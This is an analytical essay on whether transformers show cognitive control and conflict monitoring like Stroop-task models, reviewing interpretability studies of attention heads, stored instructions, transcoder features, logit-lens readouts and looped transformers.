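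If an instruction controls a pathway in a transformer, its effect should depend on what the pathway carries, whereas simply raising the logits of all colour words would have the same effect whatever the ink colour. A rise in the pathway's activity isn't enough to show control, because the model's answer may not depend on that activity. For pathways that respond to instructions, *GUIDE* (2026) therefore measures both how much the instruction changes a pathway's activity and how much the model's predictions depend on the evidence in that pathway. It tests this dependence by masking, corrupting or replacing the evidence.

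A conflict monitor's signal should rise when competing responses are active together, and it should cause stronger control afterwards. Removing the signal should eliminate that increase in control, and raising it artificially should strengthen control even when there is no conflict.

### How does an instruction act in a transformer?

In the 1990 network, the modellers turn on the task-demand units from outside, and those units act through fixed, uniform connections. In a transformer, the instruction arrives as tokens, which pass through the same layers as the rest of the prompt. Training sets the weights that determine the effect of these tokens, and no unit is reserved for the task.

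The instruction can still change how much each input matters. An attention head calculates a score for each position it can draw on, using the states of that position and the current one. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. The head multiplies what it takes from each position by that position's weight and adds up the results. Suppose a head can draw on two positions, one carrying the ink colour and the other the written word. If their scores are equal, each has a weight of 0.5. If the instruction changes the current position so that the ink's score rises by 2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12. The head then passes on more of the ink colour, whether that colour is red or green.

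The feed-forward blocks of many transformers also have gated units, which multiply one signal by another. If the instruction affects one of these signals, it can determine how much of the other gets through.

An attention head's weights sum to 1, so a head that gives more weight to the ink colour must give less to everything else. In the 1990 network, turning on the task-demand unit for colour naming leaves the word pathway as active as before. Attention could therefore suppress a distracting word more directly than a task-demand unit does, although other heads may still pass on information about the word.

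Instruction tokens can also supply the answer itself, as Wang's definitions do. But a transformer has to turn the wording of an instruction into a state that selects the task, a step that Cohen and colleagues left out of their model.

### Do transformers lack executive control?

Patel, Wang and Fan (2025) say in the *Supplementary Materials* for their Stroop study that transformers "lack an explicit implementation of executive control". That is true in the sense that the architecture has no separate controller. They make a stronger claim in their preprint, *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention* (2025), where they conclude that "executive control is lacking in artificial attention architecture".

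The stronger claim doesn't follow from the drop in accuracy on long lists. The 1990 network has control units, yet the word still determines its answer if the instruction is weak enough. Accuracy could drop because control is absent, too weak, or fading as the list grows. GPT-4o also named most conflicting ink colours correctly in short lists, and it read the words almost perfectly when the task was to read. The instruction must therefore have changed which input determined the answer.

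A model can recognise the Stroop task and still make mistakes on it. According to EurekAlert!, the researchers showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet an image of ten conflicting words without instructions. The model identified the image as a Stroop test and listed how the words and colours went together, but got only seven of the ten right. A single conversation without instructions is weak evidence about control.

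#### Instructions stored before the question

Researchers can look for control more directly by examining a model's activations. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied small open OLMo-2 models on pairs of tasks with the same questions but different instructions. For example, the model had to give either the comparative or the antonym of an adjective. The instruction always came before the adjective.

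The researchers ran the full prompt and saved the residual stream at the instruction's last token. They next gave the model the adjective with only a filler token before it, and copied the saved activations into the filler's position. This raised the correct answer's rank among possible next tokens. Copying two layers together helped more than the two separate effects added together, so testing one layer at a time can underestimate an instruction's effect.

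The saved activations meet an important part of the test for a control unit. Attention heads don't bring in information from later positions, so activations at the end of the instruction can't contain anything about the adjective that follows. They can favour antonyms in general, but they can't favour "cold" because the adjective will be "hot". The task and the answer are less clearly separated in another of the tasks, where the instruction named the possible answers by telling the model to print "yes" or "no".

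Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced which attention heads were active between the end of the instruction and the answer. For most of the tasks they compared, the active heads were nearly the same in the early layers but differed in the later ones. They conclude that the stored instruction selects the later circuits. In their account, base models also store the instruction, but it selects circuits only after instruction tuning.

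The evidence for selection is weaker than the evidence for storage. The researchers traced the paths without changing them, and only in models with 1 billion parameters. Their similarity scores for the heads compare two settings of the tracing method within a task, so the scores don't measure how much the heads differ between tasks.

*Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) describes experiments that replaced one instruction with another partway through the layers of Llama models. The outcome depended on whether the model had already taken in the original instruction. The change from reading the prompt to carrying out the instruction came at a consistent depth across the models. A task-demand unit, by contrast, stays on throughout the trial. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that most research of this kind monitors or changes activations without identifying the weights that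 carry the control.

*Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) compares how base models, instruction-tuned models and people process repeated items, and finds that instruction tuning shifts the models' default from automatic to controlled processing. This doesn't necessarily mean that tuning adds a controller, because Cohen and colleagues showed that one process can look automatic and another controlled when they differ only in strength.

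#### Attention heads that follow the instruction

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) found individual attention heads whose effect depends on the instruction. They gave four models an image with a false caption, such as a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat", and asked for the content of either the image or the caption. In almost every case, the models were less accurate than when they were given the image or caption alone. Most wrong answers came from the source the model was supposed to ignore.

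The researchers then multiplied the output of single heads in one model, Qwen2.5-VL, by values from −10 to 10. Strengthening a "promotion head" made the model report one source more often, regardless of the instruction. Strengthening a "router head" helped the model report the source named in the instruction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two sets of photographs after the researchers multiplied one head's output by 10.

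| Head strengthened | Pascal VOC, report image | Pascal VOC, report caption | CIFAR-10, report image | CIFAR-10, report caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 86.0 | 34.5 | 98.3 |
| Router | 95.2 | 92.3 | 44.5 | 98.1 |
| Image promotion | 96.3 | 55.0 | 47.5 | 90.5 |
| Caption promotion | 73.5 | 96.3 | 24.8 | 99.3 |

The image promotion head acts like a colour-naming task-demand unit that is always on. It makes the image matter more whatever the instruction is, without favouring "dog" over "cat". The router head is closer to a pair of task-demand units, because it favours the image or the caption depending on the instruction.

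Hua and colleagues found the router head using Pascal VOC, and it generally helped on other photographs too. The main exception was the set most like the Stroop task, in which the caption gave the wrong colour for a bird. Strengthening the head there lowered accuracy on captions from 78.1 to 73.2 percent. The researchers suggest this may be because the model has difficulty recognising the birds' colours.

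The router head may not be a pure control unit. The researchers changed its output at the last position of the prompt, where the model gives its answer, so the head could be copying an answer that earlier layers had already selected. Replacing the head's output with its output from a prompt with a different image could test this. If the head carries only the instruction, the model should still report the current image correctly. Multiplying the output by 10 may also produce effects that the head doesn't have in ordinary use.

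### Does anything in a transformer detect conflict?

Hua and colleagues also tested whether the models' activations show when an image and its caption disagree. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input, to separate matching pairs from mismatched ones. The probes' accuracy rose through the layers and was almost perfect at the end. It peaked at a later layer than the accuracy of probes that identified the content of the image or the caption.

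The models therefore encode the mismatch, but this doesn't make them conflict monitors. A probe can find information that the network never uses, and Hua and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't show the models use it appropriately. Two inputs can also mismatch without activating two responses. Because the information is clearest in the last layers, little processing remains for it to affect. A stronger test would be to remove this information and check whether the model handles mismatched pairs worse.

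### Hu's sequential Stroop study

Hu looked for conflict adaptation, the change in behaviour that the monitor is supposed to explain. Each image showed two coloured words, either side by side or one above the other, and the model had to name both ink colours in order. The first word served as one trial and the second as the next. With six colours, each layout had 30 congruent-congruent sequences, 120 congruent-incongruent, 120 incongruent-congruent and 360 incongruent-incongruent.

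For each sequence, Hu measured the log probability of the correct colour for the second word. In 12 of the 13 open models, when the second word was incongruent, this log probability was higher if the first word was also incongruent than if it was congruent. The layout made no meaningful difference. The remaining model, a Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters, showed the opposite pattern. It and a 32-billion-parameter version were right on every sequence, and Hu suspects the task was too easy for the larger model to show the effect.

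#### Features for words, colours and conflict

Hu studied the mechanism in InternVL 3.5 4B using transcoders, a variant of sparse autoencoders. The transcoders were trained on the language model that InternVL is built on. Further training had changed that model's weights, so the features may not fit InternVL exactly. Hu grouped features that tended to be active together and tested a group's importance by setting its features to zero.

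Features for red ink and features for the word "red" partly overlapped, unlike the separate pathways of the 1990 network. The word had more features than the ink in the early layers but fewer in the late layers. Hu sees a parallel with how people read words more automatically than they name colors. The parallel is loose, because the number of features doesn't measure pathway strength.

Hu then compared incongruent second words that followed an incongruent word with those that followed a congruent one. A group of features in layers 24 and 25 was more active after an incongruent word. Removing the group greatly increased errors on incongruent second words:

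| First word | Errors with the group | Errors without the group |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Incongruent | 2.5% | 20.8% |

When the second word was congruent, the removal had little effect.

#### Is the group a monitor or a control unit?

Hu calls these features "conflict-modulated", but their activity is the opposite of what the theory predicts for a monitor. A monitor should be less active on an incongruent trial that follows another incongruent trial, because control is already stronger. Hu selected these features for being more active on such trials, which is what we would expect from control units.

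The errors also fit a control role better than a monitoring one. Removing the group raised errors most after a congruent word, by 42 percentage points. If the group were a monitor that caused the adaptation, removing it should have taken away the benefit of an incongruent first word, so that errors after an incongruent word rose from 2.5 percent towards 17.5 and errors after a congruent word hardly changed. The group helps the model name a conflicting ink colour whichever kind of word came first.

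The group doesn't fully explain the adaptation, however. Without it, the model still made far fewer errors after an incongruent word. The gap between the two conditions grew from 15 points to 38, although the ratio of their error rates fell from seven to about three. Other parts of the model must therefore contribute to the difference.

A simpler possibility is that the signal counts mismatches. Both words are in the same image, so an image with two incongruent words contains two mismatches instead of one. Such a signal would also have met Hu's selection rule. The table below shows what each kind of signal should do when the model names the second colour.

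| First word, second word | Monitor of current conflict | Control set by the first word | Count of mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent, congruent | Low | Low | 0 |
| Congruent, incongruent | Highest | Low | 1 |
| Incongruent, congruent | Low | High | 1 |
| Incongruent, incongruent | High | High | 2 |

Hu's comparison uses only the second and fourth rows, which can't distinguish control from a count. The third row could help, because control should be as high there as in the fourth row, while the count should be lower.

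The features are also active in many contexts and have no clear interpretation. After Hu removed them, the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of naming the second colour. The group may therefore do something more general, such as maintaining the kind of answer that the instruction requires. General damage could also leave congruent words almost unaffected, because the word and the ink both support the right answer. Removing a similar group of unrelated features would show how specific the effect is.

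#### Does the design meet the human controls?

Hu cautions that conflict may simply clarify the task. The answer "red" is consistent with both reading and colour naming if the first word is "red" in red ink, but only with colour naming if the word is "blue" in red ink. The first answer is available to the model when it names the second colour, so an incongruent first word can give it a clearer example of what to do. Hu can't rule out this explanation, even though the models had explicit instructions not to read the words.

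One test would be to put the same unambiguous worked example before every image. If the advantage of an incongruent first word then disappeared, the word probably helped by clarifying the task. If the advantage remained, conflict would be a better explanation.

The design does control for repetition, which was a major problem in human studies. The two words in an image never shared a colour, either as a word or as ink. Learned pairings are also an unlikely explanation, because the models' weights didn't change during the test.

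Because the second ink never repeated a colour from the first word, it had five possibilities after a congruent word, which uses one of the six colours, and four after an incongruent word, which uses two. A model that tends not to repeat colours would therefore have a slightly easier choice after an incongruent word. This could raise the log probability of the right answer, but it probably doesn't explain a drop in errors from 17.5 to 2.5 percent.

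The sequence also differs from successive trials in a human experiment because the models received both words at once, whereas people usually respond to one stimulus before they see the next. Hu's behavioural result is therefore a good reason to look for conflict adaptation in these models, but weak evidence that they monitor conflict.

### Monitors added around a language model

Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023) built a monitor around a language model. Their planner, described in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, uses several copies of GPT-4, each with a different role. One copy, the Actor, proposes a move, and another, the Monitor, checks whether the move breaks the rules. If it does, the Monitor sends feedback and the Actor proposes a different move. Other copies choose subgoals, predict and evaluate the results of moves, and decide when the planner has reached its goal.

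The researchers tested the planner on a text version of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs under strict rules. With three disks, the planner solved nearly seven times as many problems as GPT-4 given no examples, and it proposed no invalid moves. Without the Monitor, 31 percent of its moves were invalid. Removing the planner's ability to search ahead or choose subgoals also reduced the number of solved problems but produced no invalid moves, so the effect on invalid moves was specific to the Monitor. Several copies of GPT-4 that debated the solution without separate roles also proposed invalid moves.

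Mondal and colleagues compare the Monitor with the conflict-monitoring role of the ACC, but the Monitor checks a proposed move against the rules and can output an explanation of what is wrong, while the unit in the 2001 models measures only how strongly the responses compete. The planner's Monitor is therefore closer to the error detector that Botvinick and colleagues were trying to replace.

*PsychoAgent* (2026) uses the idea of conflict monitoring more loosely, putting competing pressures, including emotional memories and standards of self-control, into the prompt of a language model that selects what to say and do. Its designers describe the connection with the ACC as a functional analogy, not a neural model. The conflict is described in the prompt, so it isn't evidence that two responses are active inside the network.

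The planner is more informative about what GPT-4 lacked. Mondal and colleagues cite an earlier finding that language models often try to move between rooms that aren't connected, but can identify the same moves as invalid when asked about them separately. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs*, a later paper on the same planner, makes the wider claim that language models can often carry out the separate functions of planning but struggle to coordinate them.

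GPT-4 could therefore detect many invalid moves, but this didn't reliably affect the moves it proposed until a program passed one copy's judgment to another copy for its next attempt. Monitored conflict requires the same kind of connection between detection and control. GPT-4, a 2023 model, needed an external program to make that connection, but different training might produce it inside a transformer. A model that writes out its reasoning can also check a proposed move before answering.

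## How much does the lack of recurrence matter?

A transformer has no recurrence within a forward pass, so activity moves only from earlier layers to later ones. This is some reason to doubt that a transformer can have the kind of co-activation found in the 2001 models, where two responses inhibit each other over many cycles, but it doesn't rule out interference. The doubt is also weaker for transformers that write out their reasoning or run the same layers repeatedly.

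### Which models need recurrence?

Cohen and colleagues describe their 1990 network as "strictly feed forward", yet a conflicting word still weakens its correct response. Its cycles and accumulators only convert this effect into a response time. A lack of recurrence therefore can't prevent interference in a transformer.

The networks in the first simulations by Botvinick and colleagues depend on recurrence. In the Stroop network, each response weakens the other on every cycle. In the word-completion network, the candidate words also send activation back to their own letters, so "FISH" and "FIND" support different letters in the blank positions.

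In the flanker network, the competition continues briefly after a wrong response. A forward pass ends when it produces its probabilities, so competition within it cannot continue after a mistake.

The lack of recurrence matters less for the loop from conflict to control. In the 2001 simulations, control changes only between trials, so the loop needs a way to carry information from one trial to the next, not feedback to earlier layers during a trial. A transformer that answers several Stroop items in one conversation can do this because its attention heads can draw on the earlier items and its own answers.

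Even mutual inhibition doesn't require feedback if it runs for a fixed number of steps. In the earlier example with two responses, when the inputs are 2 and 1, the activations are within 0.01 of their final values after five updates. A feed-forward network with five layers could reach the same values if each layer calculated one update from the previous layer and the original inputs. This is called unrolling a recurrent network.

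A transformer's residual stream could carry the inputs from layer to layer for this purpose. But the layers of an ordinary transformer have different weights, and training doesn't require them to repeat the same calculation. Unrolling therefore shows that a transformer could contain a competition that settles over several layers, but not that training produces one.

### Softmax and mutual inhibition

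Softmax looks like inhibition because raising one answer's logit lowers the probabilities of the others. The following table compares it with the recurrent example. The input to "red" is always 2, and the softmax columns treat the inputs as logits.

| Input to "green" | Activation of "red" in the recurrent network | Logit of "red" | Probability of "red" after softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.88 |
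| 1 | 0.78 | 2 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 2 | 0.50 |

In the recurrent network, a stronger "green" lowers the activation of "red", which then inhibits "green" less. In the softmax, a stronger "green" lowers the probability of "red" but leaves its logit at 2. No unit in that forward pass receives the new probability, so the drop doesn't affect the competition any further.

The difference is clearer with a third possible answer, "green". If "red" has a logit of 2 and "blue" has a logit of 0, "red" is exp(2), or about 7.4, times as probable as "blue", whatever the logit of "green". In a network where all three responses inhibit one another, strengthening "green" would generally change the ratio between the other two.

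During training, an error signal passes back through the softmax. For each example, it raises the correct token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. This changes the weights for later passes but doesn't settle a competition in the current one.

Inhibition can still occur inside a transformer before the final softmax. Research on copy suppression found that some attention heads lower the logit of a wrong token. This inhibition runs only from earlier layers to later ones, as in the 1990 network. In 1998, Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that one-way inhibition might limit their model. That limit doesn't necessarily apply to a transformer, because its many layers could let different answers suppress each other in turn.

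### Can layers stand in for time?

If each layer counts as a moment, a forward pass has a time course even though it has no feedback. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, tested this idea on 18 language models with 124 million to 405 billion parameters, as well as two vision models. (This is Jennifer Hu, not Xiaoyang Hu, who ran the sequential Stroop study.)

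The language models answered questions that have a tempting wrong answer. For example, the capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago, the largest city, may come to mind first. Control questions had a less tempting alternative, such as Marseilles for the capital of France. Other questions asked whether a whale is a mammal or a fish, or whether an argument is logically valid when its conclusion clashes with common beliefs.

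The researchers read an answer from each layer with a method called the logit lens. It takes the residual stream at a middle layer and applies the conversion that the model normally uses after the last layer. The result is a list of token probabilities, as if the model had stopped there. At each layer, they calculated

lead = ln P(correct answer) − ln P(tempting answer)

They used this lead to define two measures:

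- **Change of mind** is the tempting answer's largest lead at any layer, minus any lead it still has at the end. If "Chicago" leads by 3 at its strongest but "Springfield" wins, the score is 3. If "Chicago" still leads by 1 at the end, the score is 2.
- **Time to decision** is the layer from which the correct answer stays ahead. If the model never comes to prefer the correct answer, the score is its total number of layers.

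Both scores were generally higher for questions with a tempting wrong answer. The exceptions were the change-of-mind scores for logical arguments and for questions about gender, such as one about a carpenter who is somebody's grandmother.

On the questions about capitals, OLMo-2 13B showed the expected reversal, favouring the tempting answer in its middle layers and the correct one later. The smallest model, a version of GPT-2, favoured the tempting answer throughout, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama model favoured the correct one throughout. A strong model may therefore show no visible reversal.

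Medium-sized models tended to change their answers more than small or large ones, but they did so on the control questions too. Some of these changes must therefore have a cause other than an especially tempting answer.

Hu and colleagues also compared the models with people. In one experiment, 56 people typed the names of capitals while the researchers recorded every keystroke, including backspaces. In another, people moved a mouse towards one of two animal categories, and a path that bent towards the wrong category suggested that they were drawn to that category. Measures taken across the models' layers often predicted human accuracy, response times and movements better than the final probabilities alone.

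The improvement also held against measures from a single middle layer, so the change across layers seems to carry information of its own. But many individual correlations were close to zero, and larger models didn't always predict people better. The results suggest that some of the same questions are difficult for people and transformers, but they don't show that both resolve the difficulty in the same way.

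### Is the early answer competing?

An answer that researchers can read from a middle layer isn't necessarily competing with the final answer. Suppose one block adds 3 to the logit of "Chicago" and a later block adds 5 to the logit of "Springfield". The logit lens would show the leading answer switch from "Chicago" to "Springfield", but the two contributions might be independent, so that removing either would leave the other unchanged.

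"Chicago" might also appear because the model is retrieving facts about Illinois, without treating the city as a possible answer. The readout might also be misleading, since later layers don't have to use the residual stream the way the final conversion does. Hu and colleagues found similar results when they checked some models with the tuned lens, which trains a separate conversion for each layer. This makes a faulty readout less likely, but a trained conversion can extract information that the model doesn't use.

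The researchers read the layers without changing them, so their results can't settle the question. One could remove the information that favours "Chicago" from a middle layer, let the pass continue, and compare "Springfield" with both "Chicago" and an unrelated city such as "Denver".

| Effect on the final lead of "Springfield" | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| No change over either city | "Chicago" was readable but didn't affect the answer |
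| Larger over "Chicago" only | "Chicago" had support but didn't weaken "Springfield" |
| Larger over both cities | "Chicago" was weakening "Springfield" |

"Denver" is a useful comparison because the softmax alone can't change the ratio between the probabilities of "Springfield" and "Denver". Removing information about another, less relevant city would show whether the intervention itself had disturbed the model. Only the last result in the table would resemble inhibition, and calling it mutual would also require showing that "Springfield" weakened "Chicago".

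### Do larger models behave like people with more time?

In *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used model size as a stand-in for processing time. They drew on experiments in which people must respond at a set moment. With less than about 200 milliseconds to process the stimulus, people can only guess. With a little more time, they do worse than chance on incongruent trials because the misleading information affects them first. Beyond about 400 milliseconds, they increasingly overcome it.

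The researchers gave 47 vision-language models 4,410 questions, including versions of the Stroop and flanker tasks and photographs with misleading labels. On the standard questions, they report average accuracy of 85.2 percent on congruent trials and 56.7 percent on incongruent ones. The gap was smaller in larger models.

A harder version added another conflict to each question, and average accuracy was 63.4 percent on congruent trials and 29.7 percent on incongruent ones. Small models were at chance on both kinds of trial, while larger ones were above chance on congruent trials and below it on incongruent ones. Wang and colleagues compare this pattern with that of people who have had just enough time for the misleading information to affect them. Even the largest models didn't fully recover, whereas people eventually do.

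The paper's breakdown by task shows much less interference in the standard Stroop test. Accuracy at naming the ink colour was 96.8 percent on congruent trials and 93.1 percent on incongruent ones, and the difference wasn't statistically reliable. The breakdown is also hard to reconcile with the overall average. The lowest accuracy for any standard task on incongruent trials is 56.2 percent, and most of the others are above 80, so they can't average 56.7 percent unless the two sets of figures cover different results.

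Scores below chance show that the model wasn't guessing. Wang and colleagues argue that they also show real processing of the conflict and rule out superficial shortcuts. But a shortcut could produce the same scores, since a model that simply followed the misleading label would be right when the label matched and wrong when it didn't.

The comparison with time is also loose, because "computation" here means the number of parameters. The study compares different models, not the same model with more or less processing, and larger models can differ in their training data and design as well as their size. The results suggest that larger models often handle conflict better, but they don't show that extra processing during a trial would help a given model.

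### Written reasoning as an outer loop

A transformer can process the same question for longer by generating more text. Each token it produces becomes input to its next forward pass, so text generation as a whole is recurrent even though each pass is feed-forward. A model could write "green", detect that this was the word rather than the ink color, and change its answer to "red".

The chosen token carries very little information about the competition. If the model gives "green" a probability of 55 percent and "red" 45 percent, and "green" is chosen, the next pass receives the same token as if "green" had won easily. But the attention heads can still draw on activations at earlier positions, including any support for "red" in the middle layers, so some trace of the losing answer may survive.

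People can correct quick mistakes almost at once because the right response is already under way. A transformer has to begin another pass, and by then the mistake is part of its input. The model can then check the mistake, but seeing it in the input may also lead the model to continue as if it were correct.

In the flanker experiments by De Langis and colleagues, models trained to reason in writing did far better on incongruent trials than ordinary versions. The reasoning may have prevented mistakes rather than helped the models detect and correct them. Differences in training may also account for part of the improvement.

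A better test would insert a wrong answer at the start of the model's reasoning and measure how often the model recovered. For comparison, the same model could also answer with nothing inserted and with a neutral sentence of the same length inserted. If the model usually recovered from the wrong answer, the written text would be serving part of the function that continuing activation serves in the recurrent Stroop models.

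### Looped transformers

Some newer transformers have recurrence within the network. A looped transformer passes its internal state through the same group of layers several times before it produces a token. This resembles the 2001 models more closely than written reasoning does, because the model can keep revising a state in which several answers have support.

Repeated processing often leads to a fixed point, a state that another round would leave unchanged. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that the blocks within a loop often approach separate fixed points. Each round then takes the model through the same series of states.

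The paper also found that each round often resembles the whole sequence of stages in an ordinary transformer. A loop may therefore repeat feed-forward processing without gradually resolving a competition. According to *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), an overview of the field, the evidence that such models carry out a hidden chain of thought is mixed and depends on depth.

*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) measured how quickly a looped language model called Huginn settles. A token counted as settled once the change in its internal state from one round to the next stayed below 2 percent. Some tokens settled much sooner than others, and a later token could settle before an earlier one. A token's position in the text explained little of the difference (its correlation with the number of rounds was 0.14).

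Competition between answers could be one cause of slow settling. Under the 2 percent rule, the small recurrent Stroop network settles after four updates with the ink alone and five with a conflicting word. When both responses receive an input of 2, it takes six updates and settles on a tie, with both activations at 0.66. Slow settling can therefore be a sign of conflict, but a network can settle without resolving the conflict.

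*Looped Actor* (2026) describes a model that stops when its output probabilities settle. An earlier design it builds on stops when the internal state settles instead. The number of rounds before stopping could serve as a response time. Unlike the rules in the Stroop models, though, this one would also end the process if the probabilities were stable but evenly divided. In the 1990 model, the accumulators would continue until one response reached the threshold.

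Wang's "doctor" prompts would test this directly. Researchers could give a looped model a glossary that defines either "doctor" or the neutral word "class" as "forest", then count how many rounds the model takes to settle. If the familiar word causes competition, the model should generally take longer on the "doctor" prompt, and weakening the support for "hospital" in an early round should make "forest" rise faster. Without that second result, the extra rounds might reflect the difficulty of understanding an unusual definition.

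### What replaces reaction time and conflict after an error?

Reaction time has no direct counterpart in a single forward pass, because every token takes the same number of layers. Conflict after an error also has no direct counterpart, because the pass ends once the model produces its answer. Researchers can substitute other measures, but each has a weakness.

| Human measure | Possible stand-in | Main weakness |
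|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | The correct answer's lead in the final probabilities | It measures the strength of the answer, not how long it took |
| Reaction time | The layer from which the correct answer stays ahead | It depends on how researchers read the middle layers |
| Reaction time | The number of rounds in a looped transformer | The model may settle slowly for reasons other than conflict |
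| Reaction time | The number of tokens in written reasoning | In De Langis and colleagues' test, conflict didn't increase it |
| Conflict after an error | Support for the correct answer after the model writes a wrong one | The mistake has become part of the input |

The last comparison works best for mistakes caused by random sampling. Many language models choose tokens at random according to their probabilities. If the correct answer, "red", has a probability of 80 percent and "green" has 20, the model will still sometimes write "green". This is somewhat like the flanker network, where random noise can push the wrong response over the threshold. The model already favours the correct answer when it makes the mistake, and may produce it on the next pass.

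A mistake in which "green" was the most probable token is different. People often make mistakes in fast tasks because they respond before they finish processing the stimulus, and the rest of the processing then favours the correct response. An ordinary transformer completes every layer before it answers, so the pass has no processing left that could correct the mistake.

Early exit is a closer parallel. This technique saves computing time by taking an answer from a middle layer. In a model like OLMo-2 13B, stopping early could produce the tempting city instead of the capital that the full pass would produce. Researchers could record the early answer, then let the remaining layers run to observe how later processing corrects the mistake.
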